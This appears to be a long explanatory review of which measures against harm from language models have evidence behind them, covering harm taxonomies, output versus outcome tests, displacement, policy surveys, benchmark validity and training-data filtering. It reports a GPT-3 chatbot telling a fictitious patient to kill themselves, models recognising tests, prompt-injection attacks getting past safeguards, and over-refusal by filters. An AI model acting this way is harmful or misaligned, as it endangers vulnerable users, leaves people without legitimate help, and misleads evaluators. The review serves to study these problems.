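# Reducing harm from language models: which measures have been shown to work

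## What the harms are, where one can intervene, and what it means for a measure to work

A language model is a computer program that can write because it has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Language models can also produce insults, falsehoods, strangers' private details and instructions for dangerous acts. Developers, researchers and governments have responded with many measures, which are technical, organisational or legal steps meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Researchers also call them mitigations, interventions or safeguards.

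When people say a measure works, they may mean only that it is a sensible proposal. They may also mean that a model produces harmful text less often in tests with the measure in place, or that fewer people get hurt. Evidence about people is much scarcer than evidence from tests, and the two are easy to confuse.

### From training data to readers

Work on a model starts with developers and data workers gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some unwanted material. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. It takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts.

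Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model assigns high probability to the text in its training set. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a passage made of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, its probability is the product

p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of the next token given everything before it. Nothing in this quantity refers to truth or decency. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, draw the consequence for facts: a likely sentence need not be a correct one, and "birds can fly" is almost the same pattern of words as "birds cannot fly". In their view even a training set of nothing but true sentences would give no assurance. What one can do at this point is change the data, for example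 by taking out abusive or private documents before the model learns from them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Developers train the model to imitate good answers, or have people rate its answers and then reward it for giving the kind they preferred. Most of a chatbot's manner with users, including its refusals, comes from this stage.

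When someone types a request, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats. The same request can therefore get a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth, which is why harm from a language model is measured as a rate. A programmer who cannot retrain the model can still intervene at this stage, by shifting the probabilities or by generating several answers and discarding some.

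The model sits inside a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that checks inputs and outputs. A firm that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model controls this outer layer and usually nothing beneath it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The downloader controls every layer, and the download does not include the filters in the developer's own product. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its built-in safeguards are easier to remove.

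Finally, someone uses the text, for example by sending it in an email, posting it on social media or relying on it to decide whether to call an ambulance. Platforms, banks, schools and readers can act at this stage without the developer's help.

Changing the training data affects every later use of the model, including downloaded copies, but it is expensive and hard to revise. Developers can adjust a product filter in an afternoon, but it protects only the people who use that product.

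### The main harms

Most researchers who need a list of harms start from the taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues, mainly at the AI company DeepMind, published in 2022. It grew out of a longer paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), and sorts 21 risks into six areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that pools many earlier lists of AI risks, used the taxonomy as its initial framework, partly because the taxonomy and its sister papers were among the most cited works identified for the database. The taxonomy also marks each risk as observed or anticipated, which is useful because some of the anticipated risks have since been observed.

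The oldest of these harms are abuse and stereotypes. In one test, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, completed analogies about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. A less visible harm is that models work less well for some groups. Models of that period handled African-American English less well than standard American English, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for Javanese, a language with more than 80 million speakers. The gap between languages had narrowed by early 2026, but Bengio and colleagues report that models still tend to perform worse in languages other than English. Safeguards that work in English also sometimes fail when a request is in a language that is rare in the training data.

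A language model can give false information without anyone intending it. In an experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Other users want the falsehood because they mean to deceive people. In an early case, a college student made international headlines by using GPT-3 to write convincing fake news. Criminals now use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues call these harms well documented but note that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited.

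True text can also do harm, for example by leaking private data. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, produced phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, even without malicious prompting.

Dangerous assistance means help with weapons, cyberattacks and the like. In 2022 the taxonomy listed help with malicious code as an anticipated harm. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons.

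Language models can also harm users in distress. When a group of medical practitioners tested a chatbot built on GPT-3 by asking whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it replied "I think you should". Later systems handle such blunt cases much better. In a more recent evaluation that Bengio and colleagues describe, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused high-risk questions about suicide methods and answered very low-risk factual ones. They differed on questions of intermediate risk, such as the easiest way to buy a gun in the United States. The right response to such a question is not obvious, because a refusal can protect one person but fail another who had an ordinary reason to ask. Researchers use the term over-refusal for cases where a model declines a request that it could safely have answered.

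The taxonomy's sixth area, environmental and socioeconomic harm, includes energy use and lost jobs. Measures that act on a model's text have little effect on these harms.

### Four levels of evidence

A measure can be at one of four levels. At the lowest level, someone has proposed it. At the second, it exists as working code, a company rule or a law in force. At the third, it has passed an output test, which counts how often a model produces text judged harmful, with and without the measure. At the highest, it has passed an outcome test, which measures what happens to people's beliefs, decisions, health or losses.

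Most published evidence comes from output tests because they are easier to run than outcome tests. A researcher writes a fixed list of prompts, runs the model on them twice, and has human raters or a harm detector (a classifier that scores text for a harm such as abuse or factual error) mark the answers. This can take a day, and another laboratory can repeat it, whereas an outcome test needs people, a comparison group and more time.

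Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, explain why testing a model by itself cannot replace studying its effects on people and society. They separate three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as an example. Testing the model alone can show how often it gets facts wrong. Whether anyone is deceived depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels the text as machine-written, so evaluators have to study people using it. Damage to public knowledge at large also depends on things like fact-checking institutions and the norms of the press. They therefore treat a test of the model alone as an early indicator of harm. They collected every safety evaluation they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested only the model, while studies of the other two layers were rare.

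The balance has shifted only a little since. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites several reviews that found most safety evaluations still judged single answers to prompts written by researchers. Evaluations with human participants or longer conversations mostly treated the user as an attacker, so everyday use went largely unexamined. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a key problem for policymakers was still the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses.

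Output tests also have weaknesses. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on safety benchmarks often rise only because models become more capable in general, so a developer can present these gains as safety progress.

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that the two kinds of test can disagree. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever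 they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people given a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

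The transcripts show where communication between users and models failed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message described only part of the case. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones. Only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were not good at identifying the right one. Tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the results from human participants. When the researchers used simulated users instead, the models scored better, and the results matched those from human participants only weakly.

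The participants in the experiment were acting out a scenario and were not ill, so it measured their decisions, not their health. The models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. Still, part of the loss happened on the user's side, and improving the model's medical knowledge does not by itself fix that. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

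Researchers cannot ethically test for some harms directly, for example by giving volunteers a model and seeing whether they build a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using safe stand-in tasks instead and checking how well performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks. They concede that inferring the real danger from these results remains uncertain.

### A simple model of harm

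Some arithmetic helps to show what an output test leaves out. To a first approximation,

harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful output × chance that it affects someone × severity.

Different measures affect different factors. Limits on access reduce the number of uses. Data filtering, fine-tuning and harm detectors reduce the chance of a harmful output. A warning label or a fact-check can lower the chance that a harmful output affects anyone, and a crisis line or a bank's refund policy can make the result less severe. An output test measures only the chance of a harmful output, and it uses prompts that a researcher chose rather than those that people send.

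A measure's net benefit is the harm it prevents, minus the damage it causes and minus displacement, which is harm that moves to another model, site or method when one route is closed.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations, and 1 in 10,000 yields harmful text, which makes 1,000 cases. The company installs a filter that stops 900 of them, so the filter is 90% effective in an output test. But if 40% of the 900 blocked users (360 people) get the same text from a rival chatbot or an open-weight model, the filter prevents only 540 cases and reduces harm by 54%.

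In general, if a measure stops a share *e* of cases and a share *d* of those return by another route, harm falls by *e* × (1 − *d*). Some variations, equally invented:

| Share the filter stops | Share who get the text elsewhere | Cases prevented out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 900 |
| 90% | 40% | 540 |
| 99% | 40% | 594 |
| 90% | 20% | 720 |

Making the filter nearly perfect would prevent 54 more cases, while halving displacement would prevent 180 more. With 40% displacement, even a flawless filter could prevent at most 600 cases. So a company that has already reached 90% in its output tests may do more good by getting its competitors to install a similar filter than by improving its own.

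We then subtract the harm from side effects. If the filter also blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.1% (real detectors vary widely), it blocks about 10,000 of them, many times the number of harmful conversations. If 1 in 100 of those blocks leaves somebody without help they badly needed, and this is as bad as the average case the filter prevents, the filter causes 100 new cases and its net benefit drops to 440. Side effects also tend to fall on particular people. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2022 that fixing one risk can worsen another, and cited tools for detecting toxic language that wrongly flag marginalised groups' speech more often than other people's.

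The formula multiplies averages, which is valid only when the factors are unrelated, and they often are related. Someone who idly types a nasty request will probably give up at the first refusal, while someone planning a serious crime will rephrase, try another model, and do more damage if they succeed. The 900 cases that a filter stops may therefore be mostly mild, while the 100 it misses and many of the 360 that move elsewhere are the serious ones. Harm then falls by less than 54%, and one cannot detect this by counting cases.

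Displacement also depends on what people could do before the model existed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring this by dividing people's performance on a harmful task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, so blocking it achieves nothing, because people can do just as well with the search engine. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious warning. Few studies make this comparison. Reports on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model, usually show that the model produced harmful text but not what a motivated person could have found on the web.

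There is little evidence on the size of displacement, and the best-known case concerns a whole product rather than a filter. Italy banned ChatGPT for some weeks in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian web searches with an estimate of what they would have been without the ban. The share of searches about VPNs, services that let a user appear to be in another country, was on average 20.6 percentage points higher over the first working week. It jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three, which would be consistent with people looking for a way around the ban and finding one. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, also shows VPN searches rising during the ban and falling back once it ended, but describes this evidence as anecdotal because individuals' VPN use could not be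 observed. VPN searches do not measure harm, and most of these people presumably wanted ChatGPT for harmless work. The episode makes displacement plausible but does not provide an estimate of *d*.

*Beyond Code* estimates that, as a side effect of the ban, the productivity of the users it followed in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* found that productivity recovered fairly quickly. If it recovered because people used VPNs, the side effect faded because the ban was no longer keeping them out.

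## What the main surveys did and what they concluded

None of the main surveys of measures against harm from AI pools many trials into one estimate of how well a measure works, as some medical reviews do for treatments. Most collected descriptions of methods, expert opinions or proposals from policy documents. Those that looked for evidence of how well measures work in practice found little.

### Technical methods and their known faults

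In 2023, when few overviews existed, researchers surveyed technical methods for reducing text that is abusive, biased or false, or that reveals private information. They grouped the methods by where they intervene: the application, the model's output, the model itself or the training data. They chose this grouping because different people have access to different points of intervention.

At the application level, a harm detector scores the text, and the product then withholds it or shows it with a warning. The reviewers thought warnings useful even with an imperfect detector, because they remind people to be sceptical. But a voice assistant has no obvious way to display a warning, and someone using autocomplete may accept a suggestion despite one. The reviewers worried more about the detectors. Whether a sentence is offensive depends partly on who reads it, and toxicity detectors flagged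 African-American English disproportionately often. Researchers had trained some factual-error detectors on mistakes they inserted into correct text, and those detectors' scores matched human judgements poorly.

Output-level methods use similar detectors earlier, while the model is writing. The simplest method generates several answers and discards those that score badly. This can leave no answer to show, especially when the criterion is complex, such as factual accuracy. Other methods raise or lower the probability of each possible next word. The reviewers concluded that all of them depend on an accurate detector. In one experiment they cite, methods for avoiding toxic text also made models avoid African-American English, so they reduced abuse but excluded some speakers. A malicious user can also reverse the controls to steer a model towards hateful text.

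Researchers can change the model itself by redesigning it, using a new training procedure or fine-tuning it. The main objection to training a safer model from scratch was that most researchers couldn't afford it. Fine-tuning was cheaper and had reduced toxic text in experiments, but it could make a model less useful for other tasks. The reviewers contradict themselves on false information. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning with rewards made text more factual, but a page later they write that nobody had shown that fine-tuning reduced information-related harms.

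To filter training data, developers mostly used lists of unwanted words or simple classifiers, because better classifiers were too slow for such large datasets. These filters missed subtle abuse and deleted harmless text about sensitive subjects or in minority dialects. The reviewers did not think changing the data could deal with false statements, partly because unsupported claims are hard to define and detect.

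They advised combining measures from several levels to cover more kinds of harm and make the protection more robust, but they did not test this advice. They covered only algorithmic measures and left regulation for later work, although they thought that malicious use and the economic and environmental effects of language models would require it.

The reviewers noted that researchers routinely compared the abilities of language models on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common score, but had no comparable practice for harms or for the measures against them. When the reviewers report that a method reduces toxicity, they are relying on a paper with its own model, prompts and detector. Readers therefore cannot use these results to rank the methods, or to decide whether a company should spend more on data or on filters.

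The survey covers GPT-3 and other models of its time, and parts of it are out of date. For example, training on human ratings was then one option among many and is now an established way to shape a chatbot's behaviour. A comparison between measures was missing then and still is.

### What policy documents propose and what experts favour

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) also covered the organisational and legal steps. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, extracted 831 measures from them and sorted these into 23 subcategories. The documents included guidance from the US standards agency NIST, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

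Operational processes such as testing and monitoring made up 36% of the measures, governance and oversight 30%, transparency 21%, and technical and security measures 12%. Only nine of the 831 measures concerned model alignment, which means getting a model to follow human values and intentions. The methods the 2023 survey mainly covers are therefore a small part of what policy documents recommend. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

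The database has no data on how well the measures work. Each record consists of an identifier, a name and a description, and Saeri and colleagues write that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how measures interact. Many measures are listed without the risk they should reduce, which one would need to know before measuring their effect. The 831 entries are therefore proposals, and some are very similar. For example, ten entries from seven documents concern whistleblowers.

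Inconsistent terminology is another obstacle. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they define it differently. In an earlier survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey. People also use "red teaming" to mean different activities. If two companies say they do red teaming and one has fewer incidents, researchers can learn little from comparing them without knowing what each company did.

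One of the 13 documents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), is a survey of expert opinion on 27 measures that developers of large models could take. It covered four areas of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. For each area, the experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce the risk. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

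The team approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. Eight measures did well both in the ratings and in the experts' combinations. The table gives the share of experts who agreed that each would work, ordered from the area with the least agreement to the area with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
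| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Having outsiders review how the developer tests for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
| Having outsiders audit the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

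Of these eight, only filtering acts directly on what a model reads or writes. Training models to refuse, cleaning the training data and removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model were among the 27 measures but not among the eight. The three measures with the strongest support (incident reports, risk assessments and outside audits) produce information, so their effect depends on what people do with it, such as whether a company still releases a model after an audit finds a fault.

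The percentages are the share of experts who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, not the size of the reduction. Even if 91% agree that incident reporting would reduce a risk, the effect could be tiny. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The experts were therefore rating each measure at its best, and several objected that the effect would depend on large "ifs". Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

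Some of the agreement may simply repeat earlier expert opinion, because one criterion for including a measure was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people know most about what is practical. About 80% were academics or employees of non-profit organisations, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more worried about AI than people in industry.

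Still, expert opinion has some value when there is no better evidence. Some respondents supported incident reporting because of its record in aviation, which is a sensible reason to try it. To find out whether it works as well for language models, Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

### Whether safeguards work outside the test

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a general verdict on safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote its November supplement on safeguards and risk management, *Second Key Update*. They found that developers had better methods for training safer models and monitoring their output, but that each technique has known ways to fail. They concluded that layered safeguards offer much stronger protection than any one alone.

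The argument for layering safeguards is partly arithmetical. Suppose that a model's training, a filter and a monitoring system each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But a request that gets past one safeguard may be more likely to get past the others, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can design attacks to break each layer. The figure for a determined attacker therefore lies between one in 1,000 and one in ten, and finding it requires testing the whole system.

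Their figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get round a model's safeguards, show how much a test's result depends on the number of tries it allows. Developers reported a falling success rate for attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 7%, since 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.5. The safeguards would then have stopped about 93% of attacks in a test that allowed one try and about half in a test that allowed ten, and both figures would be correct. This calculation is a simplification, because real attackers learn from their failures and so their tries are not independent.

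Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the overall effectiveness of safeguards "remains uncertain". They gave two reasons. Models and attacks change so quickly that evaluators struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. Researchers and companies also lack shared metrics for how safeguards perform in real use.

Companies could fill part of this gap themselves, but few seem to. The update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in a G7 reporting scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. Most combined numerical metrics with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Unchecked controls may still work, but a company's description of its safeguards is usually evidence only that they exist. Bengio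 and colleagues also cite research which found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

The February 2026 edition reached the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues blamed the continuing shortage of real-world evidence on a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They also found no established way to check, before a release, whether the developer is right to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

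*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives a more exact count of how far measures have come for one group of users, people under 18. It reviewed 100 empirical studies of this group and AI, published between 2019 and 2026, and recorded whether each measure had been merely proposed, designed, built or evaluated. It also recorded which risks each measure addressed. Some measures address several risks, so there are more pairings of measure and risk than there are measures.

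| Highest stage reached | Measures | Pairings of a measure with a risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | 24 | 40 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 |
| Implemented | 14 | 25 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 52 | 80 |

A quarter of the measures had been evaluated, as had 18% of the pairings. These figures overstate how well the measures have been tested, because "evaluated" includes output tests as well as outcome tests, and Saha and colleagues found that the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. None of the 100 papers tested a safeguard after its users had had time to adapt to it. This omission is serious for this age group because several of the studies describe children rephrasing prompts or finding other ways round restrictions.

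Some cases in the review show what an evaluation can miss. Privacy lessons improved young people's knowledge, and they reported more protective habits, but the study did not establish that they later came to less harm. In another study, a writing assistant gave students step-by-step help instead of complete answers, so that they would do more of the work themselves. The weaker students came to rely on it more, because the long feedback was hard to get through in a lesson. Social workers warned that when a service has too few staff to respond, a system that detects more young people at risk creates obligations the service cannot meet. Those extra detections would still count as successes in a test of the system's accuracy.

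The review covers many kinds of AI, including systems that score families for child-welfare agencies, so its figures are not specific to language models. Saha and colleagues searched computing conferences, so evaluations in medical journals or inside companies would not appear. Of the 100 papers, 71 come from one conference, CHI, which focuses on how people interact with computers. The review counts 34 types of risk in the text but 36 in a table. Its count of measures is consistent and therefore safer to use.

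### What safety researchers measure, and why

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) analysed 69,290 AI papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% over those years and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

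These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear that safety researchers test models and leave people out. A language model read the title and abstract of each paper and assigned the paper to exactly one class. A paper can use automated metrics and also study people, so the 94% does not imply that only 6% involved anyone. A short abstract may also omit a small study with participants. The sorting calls for some caution too, because when Saeri and colleagues tried language models as assistants for their own survey, the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures. The models did better at suggesting categories, which is closer to the task in *Whose Safety?*, but a person reviewed every one of those suggestions.

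The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They counted work on discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics. A study that tested whether a less biased model led to fairer decisions would therefore fall outside the safety class, however many people took part. This division explains some of the contrast between 11% and 78%, because it put papers about harm to people and groups in the ethics class.

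Silva and Oduro argue that the institutions which dominate AI safety have defined it so as to exclude racism, and they deliberately use that definition to show the consequences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Within the research that tests measures against abuse, bias, privacy leaks and falsehood, the 94% describes only the part most concerned with powerful systems and extreme dangers.

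Even so, the figure fits what other reviewers have found. One practical reason for the pattern, besides the low cost and speed of output tests, is that a study that follows people for a year may end after the developer has replaced the model. None of the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed had the long-term design needed to detect slow effects on a child's development.

Outcome tests also need data that companies hold. An outside researcher can send prompts to a chatbot but cannot see which users a filter blocked, what those users did next or how many complained. Bengio and colleagues note in the February 2026 edition that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Developers could run such studies themselves, for instance by introducing a safeguard for a random half of their users, but they would have to decide whether to publish an unflattering result.

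Academic specialisation contributes too. Saha and colleagues observe that the researchers who study children are not the ones who shape the models. Those who study children treat the model as given and work around it. A measure that changes the model's training can therefore be designed and released without involving anyone whose job is to watch people use the model.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

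Relying on output tests is more of a problem if their scores don't track harm closely. A benchmark is valid if its score rises and falls with the thing it is supposed to measure. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that safety benchmarks varied widely in quality and that poor practices made their validity hard to judge. Companies and governments still rely partly on such tests when making highly consequential decisions about releasing a model.

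Benchmarks can fail even when models don't recognise that they are being tested. When most models score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates the better ones from the rest, although they may still differ in everyday use. Its tasks are also fixed in advance, so they cannot cover the new uses that people find after release. Bengio and colleagues call the result an evaluation gap, meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. This is a judgement about testing in general, so a developer cannot use it to work out which safety scores are wrong or by how much.

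The work on young people gives more concrete examples. Researchers had trained detectors of sexual risk on conversations in which adults posed as minors. The detectors performed poorly on the private Instagram conversations of real young people, whose language was different. Training on young people's own messages, with more of the surrounding conversation, improved the results. Detectors of emotional crisis had trouble with teenagers' slang and exaggeration, so they missed genuine distress and raised alarms over harmless talk. Adding definitions of slang helped only a little. Richer context reduced both kinds of error but required much more computing.

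In these cases, the detector could do well on one set of text but badly on another, and only a test on the second set revealed the problem. The same can happen with a chatbot benchmark if researchers write all the prompts themselves. Researchers can avoid this by collecting text from the people the measure should protect, but this is slow, and collecting children's private messages raises privacy problems.

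Red-teaming avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because testers can adapt their attacks to the system. But the result depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of testing they do and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red-teaming results are reproducible. They also stress that a team which finds no faults has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with little access or time often miss them.

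So a bad result in a safety test is more informative than a good one. A dangerous answer to a realistic request shows that the model can give that answer, even if the test's validity is disputed. If the model gives no dangerous answers, it may be safe, but it may also have recognised the test, or the testers may not have asked the right question.

### When harm is rare or catastrophic

There is a good case for relying on output tests for some harms, because researchers cannot expose teenagers to extremist propaganda to see how many become extremists, or wait for an epidemic to find out whether a filter would have prevented it. Saha and colleagues point out that researchers can instead use substitutes such as incident reports, simulated accounts and messages written as if by a young person in crisis.

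Rare harms also defeat outcome tests for a statistical reason. Suppose that researchers give a safeguard to one group of users and withhold it from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ is the share who come to harm without the safeguard and p₂ the share who come to harm with it. If the harm strikes one user in 100,000 and the safeguard halves it, n is about 4.7 million. Only a company with a very large number of users could run that experiment. If the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, there is nothing to count.

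Output tests partly share this problem. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers in 10 million conversations. When a test finds no harmful answers, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Automated attempts cost very little, so a developer can make a million of them and, if none produces a harmful answer, lower the limit to about 3 in a million. Testers can also concentrate on the requests most likely to cause a failure, which is not possible with real-world accidents. The limit then applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

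The case for output tests is thus strongest for help with weapons and similar dangers, where the harm is extreme and a single success may be enough to cause it. The safety class in *Whose Safety?* is largely work on such dangers, so part of the 94% is defensible.

It is much weaker for common harms. If 20% of people who ask a chatbot a certain kind of medical question come away with a false belief, and a new measure would lower this to 15%, the same formula shows that researchers would need about 900 people in each group to detect the improvement. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants, so a university department could run a study of this size, and it would be cheap for a company that sells the chatbot.

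## Removing harmful and private material from what a model learns

A language model cannot recite a phone number that was not in its training data, and it will struggle to explain a laboratory technique that the data did not cover. So developers try to remove unwanted text before pretraining. But a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for any team to read, and the software that sorts them misses some unwanted text and removes some acceptable text.

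### Word lists, classifiers and quality filters

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, dropped every page that contained a word from a list meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined 100,000 of the dropped pages and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

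The list also affected some writers far more than others. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each page's dialect. By that estimate, the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A word list also misses insults and innuendo that use ordinary words.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take account of more than single words. But classifiers trained on different examples flag different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. The choice of filter also affects whose mentions are removed from the training data. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions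 of Western men.

Many developers also use quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. These filters don't necessarily remove abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but let through over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, which is worse than the 85% expected from removing sentences at random. Quality filters may also become less common. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can learn from very noisy data, which weakens the commercial case for filtering at all.

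In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in four common filters. They ran three newer safety classifiers on 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Each classifier marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences as unsafe. About a third of one classifier's unsafe verdicts concerned privacy, which the four filters do not cover. The newer classifiers also make errors, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what the filters missed.

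To study wrongful removal, the team asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. One wrongly flagged sentence described how someone examines a wart. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the filters' normal error rate.

Among sentences that at least one of the audit's four filters flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. This list therefore accounts for more of the flags on text about transgender people, but the percentages do not measure how likely such text is to be removed, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

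### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Outsiders can rarely check how well a company's filter works. OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biology out of its open-weight model's training data, but Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the researcher Stella Biderman calling the big AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. Biderman had the original idea for the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model could be kept from learning information relevant to biological weapons, even when someone later tried to teach it.

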